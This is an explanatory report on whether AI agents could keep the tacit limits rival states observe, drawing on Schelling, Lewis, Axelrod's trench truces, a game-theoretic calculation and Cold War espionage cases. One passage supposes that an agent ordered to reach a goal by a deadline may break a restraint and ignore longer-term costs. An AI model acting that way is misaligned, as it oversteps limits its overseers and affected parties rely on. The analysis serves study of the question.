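# Whether AI agents can respect the unwritten rules between rival states

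## What are unwritten rules between rival states, and how do they hold?

Unwritten rules between rival states are limits that the rivals expect each other to observe, though they never formally agreed to them. States keep them because a breach invites a response. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) listed several that he believed the United States and the Soviet Union were then keeping. American bombers on patrol stayed on their own side of lines that the Soviets could presumably recognise. Neither power jammed the other's military communications or waged a hidden war of attrition under the sea, and both abstained from assassination. As far as Schelling knew, no American had ever explained the bomber lines to the Soviets, and the crews just kept to them, perhaps conspicuously, and left the Soviets to notice.

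People made and kept those rules, but some of the conduct they cover could now pass to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. Today it is usually built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. Agents have obvious uses in cyber operations, surveillance and negotiation, and rivals observe unwritten limits in all three. Whether agents can respect such limits is largely an open question. Almost no study has tested an agent on a real convention between states, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory games and simulated tasks, and any conclusion about states has to be inferred from it. Making that inference requires a clear idea of what the unwritten rules are and why people respect them.

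### Telling an unwritten rule from its neighbours

Even specialists have not settled the vocabulary. In *Review Essay 56*, the political scientist Miles Evers (2021) recalled asking a colleague how rules, norms, practices and habits relate; the colleague laughed and said that nobody knows. This report therefore has to choose some of its own definitions. A norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct, written or unwritten, backed by disapproval or penalty. A convention is a regular way of acting that each party follows because it expects the others to, even though another way could have worked. A sanction is any response that penalizes a breach or expresses disapproval of it, from a private protest to retaliation. An unwritten rule between rivals can combine features of a norm and a convention, in a mix that varies from case to case.

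When diplomats negotiate formally, Schelling observed, they may agree on words without agreeing on what they mean, but the words still leave a record of what each side took on. An informal understanding leaves no such record, so it is only as good as its clarity. Treaties also come with rules about how they can be changed and enforced. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated primary rules, which forbid or require certain acts, from secondary rules, which govern how primary rules change and who enforces them. Evers gives the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties as an example of the secondary kind. Unwritten rules between rivals mostly lack secondary rules, so a state that wants a different rule has little choice but to act differently and see what happens.

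Customary international law also has no signed text. It forms when states regularly act in a certain way and believe the law requires them to. A government can keep its bombers behind a line without believing that the law requires it.

Voluntary norms create no obligation, even when states write them down. *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (Fischerkeller 2018), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, reviews the record in cyberspace. United Nations expert groups suggested voluntary norms in their 2013 and 2015 reports, but the talks stalled in 2017. Presidents Obama and Xi pledged in 2015 that neither country would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial gain, but the paper cites later evidence that operatives based in China continued such theft. A written norm can therefore exist without the expectation that makes a rule. Rivals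 can also share an expectation that they have not written down. In 1960, Schelling thought that both superpowers would probably hold back nuclear weapons in some limited war, each on condition that the other did, even though officials on both sides often seemed to denounce the idea.

Plain deterrence is harder to separate from an unwritten rule. According to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, a deterrent threat can be passive and static, with one side setting up a trip wire and leaving the next move to its opponent. The opponent may stay put without sharing any idea of acceptable conduct or expecting the other side to hold back in turn. An unwritten rule also contains a threat, but each side threatens the other, and the threat attaches to a line that each expects the other to recognise. The two still overlap. Schelling thought that any arms-control agreement is enforced mainly by the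 expectation that each party will abstain only if the other does.

Finally, a state may hold back because it sees no profit in acting, so restraint alone is weak evidence of an unwritten rule. According to the review article *When the Fighting Has to Stop* (1967), in perhaps most wars since the Middle Ages one or both sides could have done significantly more against the enemy and chose not to. Schelling gave civil defence as an example of a doubtful case. The American government was extraordinarily averse to building shelters, and he suspected that this was partly, but only partly, because it feared opening a new branch of the arms race.

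Restraint is evidence of an unwritten rule when a state had the means to act and something to gain, but held back and expected its rival to do the same. The best evidence usually comes when one side stops holding back. If the other side then protests or retaliates in a way it does not over ordinary hostile acts, it probably saw the restraint as a rule.

### Lewis on convention

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis published the standard account of how people can share a rule without having agreed on it, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes it as arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis began with what he called coordination problems. For example, two people are cut off during a phone call. Both want to resume, and they will if exactly one of them calls back while the other waits. Neither much minds who calls, so each has to act on a guess about what the other will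 do, while the other is guessing about them.

A convention, on this account, is a regularity that solves a problem of this kind whenever it recurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the conditions. Everyone conforms and expects everyone else to. Everyone wants the rest to conform, as long as nearly all do. Another regularity could also have solved the problem, as driving on the left would where people drive on the right. All this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

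Explicit agreement is a very effective source of the expectations behind unwritten rules, but Lewis, in *Convention*, treated it as only one among several. People can also settle on an option that stands out, or do what worked last time. But a precedent can be read in more than one way, which matters a good deal for states. Say I rang you yesterday, the line failed, and I called back. Today you ring me and it fails again. If the precedent is that I call back, I should call; if it is that the original caller does, you should. Lewis's answer was that people mostly notice the same resemblances between cases and ignore the rest, and that a run of varied cases rules out the wrong readings. Rival states get few cases, and no two are much alike. If one side expels a few diplomats over a hacked ministry, it is unclear whether it has accepted the hacking of ministries in general, of that ministry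 alone, or only when nobody publishes the files. Nobody can assume that a party with a very different history will notice the same resemblances.

A deeper difficulty is that restraint between rivals is often not a convention in Lewis's sense. No driver wants to be the only one on the wrong side of the road, but a state that spares its rival's power stations may well prefer to attack them while its own are spared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the economist Robert Sugden with the general objection that when each party wants the other to cooperate whatever it does itself, stable reciprocity can emerge, but it does not solve a coordination problem. Sugden would widen the definition of convention to include such cases.

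Rival states face two separate problems in keeping an unwritten rule. They have to arrive at the same limit, which is a coordination problem, and each needs a reason to respect that limit when exceeding it would benefit them.

### Finding the line

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Thomas Schelling studied how rivals search for a line through tacit bargaining, which means reaching an understanding through actions and responses instead of explicit talks. When tacit bargaining works, it relies on focal points, options that stand out to all parties so that they can converge on one without communicating. Schelling tried out the idea by giving questionnaires to small, informal samples of people.

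In one problem, two commanders each had to draw on a map the line their troops would occupy, without communicating. Each wanted as much land as possible, but neither wanted a clash, which would follow if the lines overlapped or left a gap. The map had roads, houses and one river. Of the 22 people commanding one side, 14 drew their line exactly along the river, and so did 14 of those on the other side. The other 15 people drew 14 different lines, and one of the 56 possible pairings between the two sides matched. Roads were as plausible as the river in principle, but there were several, and nothing on the map singled one out.

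The river can also stop a retreat, Schelling argued, because troops who fall back to it expect the enemy to expect a stand there. If they give up another hundred yards, there is no further place where anyone would expect them to hold. He made the same point about haggling. A bargainer who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold there, but one who comes down to 49 will be expected to keep conceding.

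Schelling's main conclusion for war was that tacit limits have to differ in kind from the alternatives, because a difference of degree gives the two sides nothing to converge on. In the Second World War Japan used gas in China, but the main powers in Europe did not use it against one another, and their understanding was largely tacit. Other limits might have been fairer or more sensible, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only by defenders, or only after a warning. But each raises questions about how much and where, which enemies who cannot talk have no way to settle, and a rule of "no gas" avoids those questions. In Korea the belligerents could converge on the peninsula, the river on its northern border, the thirty-eighth parallel, and the distinction between atomic weapons and all others. Washington and Moscow also both kept quiet about the Soviet pilots who flew there in secret.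 When the United States helped the French in Indochina, it sent material but no men. Schelling thought it could have added aircraft and still shown where it would stop, but it could hardly have sent a few ground troops and persuaded anyone that the number would stay small.

Lines that stand out need not be fair or convenient. Schelling's players often accepted the worse share because they knew the other side expected it of them. Such lines also stop standing out when people have too much other information. In another problem, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax without communicating, and most split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added facts about family size and spending habits, most people on both sides chose an even split, though they could still have divided the tax by income.

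Questionnaires of this kind are limited evidence of how rival governments would behave. The players shared a culture, had complete instructions, and knew that both would lose if they failed to match. Governments in a crisis have little of that. Schelling himself wrote that the limits in Korea and the restraint over gas were better evidence that limited war was possible than all of his reasoning, which could only suggest where to look for terms. *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion*, a chapter in a later history of American military thought, makes the more basic criticism that bargaining presupposes a shared process for reaching agreements, even tacit ones, and that an enemy may not be taking part in one.

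Schelling raises the same worry about signals, which are acts or statements meant to tell a rival about one's intentions or limits. In his arms-control article, he imagined the United States putting more missiles in submarines, where they would survive a surprise attack and so need not be fired in haste, and hoping the Soviets would do the same. But Moscow might see only an increase in missiles. Schelling wrote that for an act to work as an offer, the rival has to be able to recognise the proposal in it and work out what would count as reciprocating.

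Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist of the same generation, thought such limits required less understanding than this. In his study of escalation, which he defined as a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side regards as significant, he used the term "agreed battle", crediting it to his colleague Max Singer. Kahn held that when both sides accept limits, they in effect have an agreement, even if nobody has made it explicit or understands it well. This does not imply a conscious exchange or an intention to keep to the limits permanently. The parties learn by interacting which moves are within the rules and which are escalation. Fischerkeller, who quotes these passages, notes that Kahn did not explain how the parties learn this, and turns to Schelling for the mechanism. He also extends Kahn's term to "agreed competition", in which states compete in cyberspace below armed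 conflict, within limits they tacitly accept.

Kahn and Schelling agreed that a broken rule is hard to replace. Kahn considered the boundary between using and not using nuclear weapons the clearest one available once a war has begun, according to a collection of his remarks from the Hudson Institute, which he helped to found. He expected two or three uses to wear it away, and he thought the danger of runaway escalation was greater from the second or third use onward than at the first. He wrote that states can seldom restore a custom they have shattered, because they have no legislature to make new rules. Schelling gave this as a reason for obeying. A side may accept a limited defeat rather than break a rule, because the two sides might not find another in time.

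### Stopping at the line

That fear is one reason to keep a rule, but a more ordinary one is that the rival will retaliate. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the trenches of the First World War as his historical case in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He relied on a study by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had read diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions.

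In quiet sectors of the Western Front, battalions of about a thousand men faced each other for weeks across 100 to 400 yards, and they often shot to miss. Axelrod treated this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In his model, each side does best when it shoots in earnest while the enemy holds back (T), next best when both hold back (R), worse when both shoot in earnest (P), and worst when it alone holds back (S). In a single encounter, each side therefore does better by shooting in earnest, whatever the other does. But each side faced the same men every day, so it could base its conduct on what the other had done before.

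The restraint began mostly unplanned. Both armies brought up rations after dark, so the guns fell quiet at that hour, and men grew careless and then got used to the quiet. Heavy rain stopped the fighting in places, and it did not always resume when the weather cleared. Some units arranged truces by shouting to the other side, but commanders court-martialled soldiers for it and spoken truces became rare. Unspoken ones were much harder to stop. One soldier reasoned that the British could easily have shelled the road full of German ration carts, but the Germans would then have stopped the British from eating as well.

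Several habits kept the arrangement going. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, to show what they could do if they chose. A breach commonly drew two or three shots in return for each one fired. The side that had started the trouble tended not to answer again, and many shots missed, so exchanges died down. About every eight days a battalion changed places with the one behind it, and the departing men told their replacements what the understandings were. Once, a German salvo landed while both sides were standing in the open. A Saxon soldier climbed up and called across that they were very sorry and that it was the Prussian artillery's fault. Without that apology, the British would have had good reason to treat the salvo as a betrayal by the men opposite.

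Soldiers could also keep to the arrangement while appearing to fight. In one sector the British fired a gun at the same target at seven every evening, so regularly that Germans crept out beforehand to watch the shell burst. The generals behind the lines saw this as aggression, but the men at the front took it as a promise that the shelling would stay predictable.

Raids ended the truces. The high commands ordered parties of ten to two hundred men into the enemy's trenches, and because a raid produced either prisoners or casualties, nobody could fake one. After a raid, neither side knew what to expect next. Headquarters now controlled the size of the reply, so the men who understood the rule could no longer act on it, and retaliation no longer died down. Axelrod notes that the British command wanted to show its French allies that it was doing its part and had not set out to destroy the truces.

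An article at Good Authority, a political science site, calls the game-theoretic reading a misapplication of game theory and notes that the political scientist Joanne Gowa made the same point in a 1986 review. The ordering T > R is an obvious assumption to challenge. If firing in earnest mainly drew fire onto the man who fired, holding back was the safer choice, and there was no temptation for reciprocity to overcome. *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, by the sociologist Kazuo Seiyama (2018), raises a different problem with the popular account, in which both sides play tit for tat, each copying the other's last move. Under strict tit for tat, a single hostile shot would set off endless retaliation. In the trenches, snipers and artillery occasionally attacked and the other side retaliated, yet the violence stayed within bounds. Seiyama's objection seems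 right, and it brings the trenches closer to Kahn's agreed battle than to a complete truce, because the men shared a sense of how much violence was normal and how much called for an answer.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows what reciprocity requires. Let T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, and suppose two states meet repeatedly. Each gives the next round a weight δ, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one, so a government that thinks only of this month has a δ near 0. If either state catches the other in a breach, both give up restraint for good. A breach is detected and attributed with probability q, where attribution means working out who carried out an operation and on whose behalf.

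A state that keeps the rule earns 3 in every round, worth 3/(1−δ) in all. A state that breaks it once earns 5 now. Afterwards, with probability q, it earns 1 in every later round, and otherwise restraint continues as if nothing had happened. Keeping the rule is at least as good when

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δ[qP + (1−q)R]/(1−δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T−R) / ((T−R) + q(R−P)).

The patience threshold is 2/(2+2) = 0.5 if every breach comes to light, and 2/(2+0.5) = 0.8 if only one in four does. So two moderately patient rivals who would keep a rule when every breach is exposed can break it when most breaches stay hidden, even if neither side's aims have changed.

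False alarms do further damage. Suppose that in each round of honest restraint there is a chance f that one side wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, and retaliates for good. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (T−R) / ((1−f)(T−R) + (q−f)(R−P)).

| Chance that a breach brings retaliation (q) | Chance of a false alarm per round (f) | Weight on the future needed (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
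| 1 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.00 (restraint fails) |

False alarms shorten the peace that a state would protect by following the rules. At f = 0.10, the first false alarm arrives in the tenth round on average. False alarms also narrow the gap between how guilty and innocent states fare, which is the whole incentive to comply.

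The natural remedy is to limit how long punishment lasts. Suppose that every breach comes to light and that both sides return to restraint after a fixed number of bad rounds. With these payoffs, one round of punishment is too little, because the later loss of 2 counts for less than the immediate gain of 2. Two rounds work if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54, which is nearly as good as punishing for ever. Soldiers settled on retaliating two or three for one without knowing the algebra, which gives the theory some support. But when only one breach in four comes to light, punishment has to last at least five rounds to deter breaches. Secrecy therefore pushes states towards harsher punishment when they are also most likely to blame the wrong party. In Sugden's version of tit for tat, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a player who defects by mistake accepts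 the punishment without retaliating.

In the model, both states know the payoffs and what counts as a breach, whereas real rivals have to work these out as they go.

### Four tasks for an AI agent

For an AI agent, respecting an unwritten rule involves four separate tasks, and an agent could do well at one and badly at another.

An agent has to recognise an unwritten rule from a record of what rivals did and how others reacted, and that record, like the precedent of the dropped call, can be read in several ways. Normative competence is the general ability to work out from behaviour and sanctions which conduct a group permits, and to act accordingly. Newcomers to a trench had an experienced soldier to tell them the rules, but an agent may have only what its training and instructions contain.

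An AI agent has to keep the rule even when that means giving up an advantage. The calculation above compares a gain now with losses spread over the future, and an agent ordered to reach a goal by Friday may ignore those losses unless somebody has designed it to count them. The raids also suggest that superiors who reward only results they can measure may remove a restraint they did not know existed.

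When the other side breaks the rule, the agent has to respond in proportion, with enough force to discourage cheating but not so much that the exchange continues. It also has to allow for the chance that the alarm was false or that someone else was responsible.

An AI agent also has to make itself understood. A rival that finds foreign code in its electricity network has to decide whether the code is there for espionage or for pre-positioning, which means placing access or code in a rival's systems that could later be used to disrupt them. Strict orders to touch nothing do no good unless the rival can see or infer the intruder's restraint, and the rival may not even know whether a person or a machine made the choice. The next sections begin with the limits states have actually kept, then test each of the four tasks.

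## Which unwritten rules have spies and covert forces kept?

The public record on spies and covert forces is poor because governments may keep files closed for decades. This matters for AI agents because they learn mostly from published text. In several of the best-known cases, a careful outsider who had read everything available at the time would have inferred a different rule from the one the rivals were keeping.

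### The secret air war over Korea

From late 1950 until the spring of 1953, Soviet pilots fought American pilots over North Korea. In Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a set of scholarly reviews, the political scientist John Schuessler notes that the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly fighters and man anti-aircraft guns, and that they took part in every major air battle. According to Soviet records, these crews shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft, though American records show far fewer losses to them.

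Stalin limited and hid this help. He feared giving the United States a pretext for a nuclear attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*. In October 1950 he broke a promise to Mao that the Soviet Union would handle the air war. He also pulled Soviet advisers out of North Korean divisions so that the enemy couldn't capture them. When Soviet airmen did go into combat, their aircraft carried Chinese or North Korean markings. Their commanders kept them away from the front line and the open sea, where the enemy might capture a pilot who bailed out.

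During the Korean War, the United States knew that it was fighting Soviet pilots but did not make this public. The Americans found out by listening to Soviet ground controllers direct the pilots over the radio, according to an account in RallyPoint's *Korean War*. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) recounts that intelligence memos in late 1951 and early 1952 described a "de facto air war" between the United Nations and the Soviet Union, and that the CIA put the number of Russians involved at up to 30,000. Paul Nitze, who then headed policy planning at the State Department, later explained that the public would have demanded retaliation and the government did not want a war with the Soviets, as quoted by the history site Korean War Educator. Even American pilots were never officially told, but they traded rumours about whom they were fighting and suspected the truth,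 according to Air & Space Magazine's *To Snatch a Sabre*.

The United States set its own limit by ordering its pilots not to cross the Yalu River into China except in limited circumstances. This gave enemy fighters a refuge on the far bank. Some pilots, eager for kills, crossed anyway. RealClearHistory's *Korean War's Ghost Pilots and Mystery Planes* (2012) reports that they kept these trips secret and occasionally destroyed gun camera film or gave a false location for a kill. As a result, even the secret American files are wrong in places, and some Soviet records appear more accurate.

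On 18 November 1952, Soviet jets and US Navy fighters fought over the Sea of Japan, well away from the Yalu, and four pilots died, according to *Panther vs. MiG* (Liebman 2022). Each government had an obvious occasion to accuse the other, but both denied that the fight had happened.

During the Korean War, the superpowers could fight each other within a small area as long as neither admitted it. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953) records how many aircraft the Soviet corps had counted as shot down. An outsider who followed the war in the newspapers would have concluded that the superpowers were keeping a rule against fighting each other at all. Someone who had learned that rule would have mistaken the first intercepted Russian voice for a grave breach, and would have wrongly seen no harm in publishing the recording.

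### Knowing and acknowledging

In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that a government may keep its enemy's secret because both sides want to control escalation. He thinks a limited war can grow because hawks at home demand retaliation and because rivals misread each other's intentions. Secrecy helps with both problems. Leaders can more easily let an attack pass if their public has not heard of it. A state that intervenes secretly also shows its rival that it cares enough to act but still wants to keep the war small.

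Carson's earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), calls the rival's silence "tacit collusion". Carson borrowed from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. Both governments can see what happens backstage, while the public sees only the performance, in this case a war with clear limits.

Carson distinguishes between knowing about an act and acknowledging it. American aid to the Afghan rebels in the 1980s was widely reported, but Washington still gained something by not admitting it. An admission makes it harder for the other side to ignore the act, and it can also have legal effects. Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that acts a state refuses to admit cannot count towards customary law. In *Austin Carson* (2019), an interview published by E-International Relations, Carson said that publicising a rival's breach of well-known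 limits signals to the rival that the accuser does not care much about those limits.

Governments may therefore hide a breach to protect a rule. Carson and Allison Carnegie found that American leaders kept quiet about some states' nuclear programmes, including Israel's, because they feared that exposure would make other governments doubt the rules against proliferation and start programmes of their own. Anyone who tries to learn such rules from public punishments will miss these cases and may take the silence for permission.

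Carson tested his theory on interventions in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and it got both the outcome and the reasons right in 12 of the 16. Reviewers in Goddard's roundtable still had doubts about how widely it applies. Dan Reiter pointed out that an operation's size partly determines whether a state can hide it. China needed a huge army to drive the Americans back in Korea, so it couldn't hide its soldiers and could only call them "volunteers", and nobody has explained why such transparent labels help. Jessica Weeks noted that in Carson's theory a state is more likely to keep a rival's secret when others are keeping it too, which doesn't explain how they all start keeping it.

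Schuessler's objection matters more for predicting what rivals will do next. He suspects that states fought in secret mainly in wars they could accept losing, and he would not expect the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. The Korean War is not evidence against his view, because neither superpower was fighting for its survival there. Carson himself sees a drawback even when collusion works, because a state that trusts its rival to keep quiet may intervene more readily.

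Governments also have less control than they did in 1952 over who finds out about covert action. Winter-Levy lists commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators among the things that now expose it. One of his examples is Bellingcat, a research group that apparently identified the Russian agents in the Skripal case.

### How rival services treat each other's spies

Intelligence services often catch one another's officers, and the usual penalty is mild. An officer who poses as a diplomat has legal immunity, so the host country can do little more than expel him. Treaties establish these rules, but they don't set how many people the other side may expel in reply. In September 1985, after a KGB officer defected to London, Britain expelled 25 Soviet officials and Moscow expelled 25 Britons. Britain then expelled six more, Moscow did the same, and the expulsions stopped. An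 equal number is a focal point in Schelling's sense, because both sides can recognise it as a reply and as a place to stop.

Jack Devine, a long-serving CIA officer, describes a gentlemen's agreement between the American and Soviet services not to attack each other physically, forge each other's currency or meddle in each other's politics (Masters and Devine, *Are Cold War Spy-Craft Norms Fading?*). He calls it the "Moscow rules" and dates it to roughly the Stalin era. His account is more reliable on violence than on meddling, since both services ran propaganda throughout the Cold War. To his knowledge, Moscow has never assassinated CIA staff, though he allows for a possible exception in the unexplained case of American and Canadian diplomats in Cuba.

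The restraint covered few people beyond the services themselves. Soviet agents killed exiles and defectors, and in the early Cold War the CIA planned or attempted to kill several foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro. Schelling's 1960 list of tacit limits included assassination, without qualification. Yet a KGB agent had killed the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera in Munich in 1959, and the KGB's role became known after the killer defected in 1961. Even an able outsider like Schelling seems to have drawn the limit too widely, because he did not know of the cases that would have narrowed it.

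Officers had better ways of learning the limits. Russian services teach these limits, according to Time, and the two sides could also discuss them. In the 1980s, senior CIA and KGB officers could meet and raise complaints through a private line known as the Gavrilov channel. Something like it still existed in 2024, when a Kremlin spokesman quoted in Sputnik News' *Kremlin Reveals Details of Prisoner Swap With Western Countries* (2024) called contacts between the CIA and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, the main channel for that year's exchange. These rules are therefore less tacit than the bomber lines Schelling described.

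Unlike the high commands of the First World War, the Soviet leadership supplied some of the restraint. Devine cites defectors and smuggled KGB files as evidence that the leadership scrapped many of the KGB's most lethal proposals.

### The poisoning of Sergei Skripal

Spies who are caught without diplomatic cover usually go to prison, and governments sometimes trade them. BloombergQuint's *Russian Spy Presumed Poisoning May Change All the Rules* (2018) counts at least a dozen exchanges before 2010. According to Prospect's *The Skripal assassination* (2018), the accepted rule was that an exchanged spy and his family were no longer targets.

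Sergei Skripal was a colonel in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. A Russian court convicted him of treason in 2006, but in 2010 President Medvedev pardoned him and Russia sent him to the West in a prisoner exchange. He settled in Salisbury under his own name. On 4 March 2018 he and his daughter Yulia collapsed from a military nerve agent that two Russian agents had put on his front door handle. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after contact with a bottle of the poison that the attackers had left behind. The public inquiry's report, Hughes (2025), *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess*, concluded that nobody would have tried to kill Skripal without President Putin's approval. Russia denies any involvement and took no part in the inquiry.

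Many Western commentators declared the old rule dead, but a comment from the Russian side is better evidence that it had existed. Nikolai Kovalyov, a former head of the FSB, said that an operative's family has immunity because striking at wives and children could start a blood feud. He argued that Russian guilt was therefore "illogical", according to The Moscow Times' *Ex-FSB Chief Says Spies Do Not Poison Relatives Following Unwritten Law*. He had an obvious motive to defend Russia, but he did so by affirming the rule.

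Skripal and British officials had also relied on the rule. Skripal told the inquiry that he turned down a change of name partly because he had a presidential pardon. British officials thought an attack unlikely, and Hughes found that judgement reasonable, although he criticised them for not regularly recording their risk assessments. Hughes contrasted Skripal with Alexander Litvinenko, whom assassins poisoned in London in 2006. Litvinenko had defected and campaigned loudly against Putin, and Russia had never punished him, whereas Skripal had served time and Russia had released him for its own advantage.

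The public record before 2018 was weaker evidence of a rule against killing exchanged spies than it looked. Warsaw Institute's *Russia Monitor* states that nobody had killed an exchanged spy before then. But if each exchange carried a one-in-ten chance of a later killing, twelve exchanges would still pass without one 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). Most of the exchanged spies may also have been safe simply because they no longer mattered to anyone.

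It is also unclear which rule Russia broke. Mark Galeotti, a specialist on the Russian services, wrote in The Moscow Times' *Former Russian Spook Incident Suggests the Spy Rules Are Breaking* that former spies typically tell their hosts what they know and then semi-retire. Putin said in October 2018 that Skripal had kept cooperating with foreign services. In *Home Affairs*, Lewis (2025), a British MP, raised similar press speculation in Parliament. If Moscow believed Skripal was still cooperating, the rule may have protected only spies who stayed retired, and Russia may have been punishing what it saw as a breach by the other side. Hughes accepted that such a belief would have raised the risk, whether or not it was true, but he thought the most likely purpose was a public demonstration of Russian power. Prospect suggests instead that Putin did not feel bound by a bargain made while Medvedev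 was president. Each explanation fits what outsiders know, and each implies a different rule for the next exchanged spy.

The response was much harsher than is usual for spying. Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats, Moscow expelled 23 Britons, and more than twenty other countries together expelled over a hundred Russians. When the inquiry reported in December 2025, Britain imposed sanctions on the whole GRU and summoned the ambassador, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Novichok victim's family call for change as they criticise inquiry report* (2025). Some of that anger must have been about the weapon, however. Russia had signed a treaty banning chemical weapons, so the attack broke a written rule as well as an unwritten one, and the size of the response cannot show how much each rule mattered to governments.

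Intelligence services still trade prisoners, but the people traded no longer have to be spies. In August 2024 the United States and Russia carried out their largest exchange since the Cold War (Domańska, Żochowski and Rodkiewicz, 2024, *Major East–West prisoner exchange*). Soviet-era exchanges traded spies for spies, whereas this exchange of 24 people included criminals, hostages and dissidents, according to GIS Reports' *The different aspects of a prisoner swap*.

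### From the U-2 to the satellite

American U-2 aircraft began photographing the Soviet Union in 1956 from heights that Soviet weapons could not reach. Soviet radar tracked them, and Moscow protested but said little about the flights in public. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought one down. Washington said a weather aircraft had strayed off course, and Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot, Gary Powers, was alive and in Soviet custody. Khrushchev said he was willing to believe that President Eisenhower had not known about the flight. Eisenhower declined the excuse and took responsibility. Khrushchev demanded an apology at the Paris summit that month, and the summit collapsed when he did not get one.

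Khrushchev had known about the flights for four years, but the crisis came when the two governments could no longer pretend they weren't happening. This fits Carson's distinction well, although a live prisoner and a wrecked aircraft would have been hard to ignore in any case. The United States stopped flying over Soviet territory, and in 1962 it traded a Soviet spy for Powers.

The Soviet Union came to tolerate satellite photography, although its reaction to U-2 flights had suggested in the summer of 1960 that it would not. That August the United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite. The film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Soviet diplomats tried to have the United Nations condemn spying from space, but they dropped the demand in 1963, when the Soviet Union had spy satellites too. A satellite takes the same kind of picture as a U-2, but it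 has no pilot to capture and passes above the airspace that states claim. The Soviet Union had also sent Sputnik over other countries in 1957 without asking.

The two governments wrote part of this understanding into the arms agreements of 1972. Each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification, and not to impede them by deliberate concealment. The agreements did not define the phrase, so an outsider could not have learned from the text what it covered. Both governments knew that it included spy satellites, but the United States did not publicly admit to photographing from orbit until 1978.

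### Spheres of influence

A sphere of influence is an area that a great power dominates and keeps its rivals out of. *Understanding spheres of influence in international politics* (2019) describes spheres as practices of control and exclusion. Any rule between the superpowers concerned exclusion, with each staying out of the other's area. The smaller states under their control had not agreed to that control.

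Keal (1983), in *Contemporary understanding about spheres of influence*, explains how observers inferred an unwritten understanding between the United States and the Soviet Union about what each would let the other do. The United States sent troops into the Dominican Republic in 1965, and the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Washington denounced the invasion but acquiesced in it. The two powers justified their actions with the Johnson and Brezhnev doctrines, which observers found similar because both powers claimed special rights within a sphere. Both governments denied that any understanding existed. The United States could not reconcile one with the equality of sovereign states, and the Soviet Union claimed to be acting for socialism, which ruled out a deal with a capitalist rival.

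American propaganda called for the liberation of Eastern Europe, but Eisenhower passed up the chance to intervene in Hungary in 1956 and Johnson did the same in Czechoslovakia in 1968, according to RealClearWorld's *Since When Does America Oppose Spheres of Influence?* (2022). The public rhetoric was a poor guide to what the United States would do. Many Hungarians had expected Western help. About 2,500 people died in Hungary, and some 200,000 fled the country.

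The arrangement was partly explicit at first. Bideleux and Jeffries write in *Introduction* that Churchill and Stalin divided influence in south-eastern Europe by percentages in 1944, leaving Hungary and most of the Balkans to the Soviet Union. Churchill, they remark, seems not to have considered that other European governments might be entitled to a say. Stability between rivals is therefore not enough to show that a rule deserves respect.

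When the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, the United States imposed a naval blockade and threatened further military action. Moscow withdrew the missiles, and in public the only thing it got in return was an American promise not to invade Cuba. Washington had also privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Anyone who studied only the public settlement would have overestimated how much American firmness had achieved.

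### Fear, convenience or rule?

A sceptic could explain most of this history without unwritten rules. Stalin feared American bombers, American leaders feared a wider war, and Eisenhower could not have saved Hungary without taking too great a risk. On this view, historians later interpreted the restraint they found in the files as an understanding between the two sides.

Unwritten rules rest partly on fear, so showing that a state held back out of fear does not settle whether it was following one. The test is whether each side also expected the other to hold back. Records from the time are good evidence of this because hindsight cannot have shaped them. Carson found records of Nazi Germany tracking Soviet involvement in the Spanish Civil War and adjusting its own to avoid emboldening hawks in France and Britain. These records show that Germany carefully managed how it appeared to France and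 Britain, but they do not by themselves show that it had an understanding with Moscow.

The silence over Korea is better evidence of an unwritten rule. Washington was certainly afraid of its own voters, but its silence was useful only while Moscow kept quiet too. If Soviet newspapers had boasted about shooting down Americans, Washington would have had nothing left to hide. Each government's silence depended on the other's, so this was close to a convention in Lewis's sense, and both governments wanted it out of fear.

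A change in a state's capabilities can also distinguish the two readings. The Soviet Union tolerated the U-2 until it could shoot one down, which suggests that it had lacked the means and had never accepted a rule. By 1968 it had tested a weapon that could intercept satellites, but it still left American ones alone. It had satellites of its own to protect, so restraint was convenient as long as the Americans also held back.

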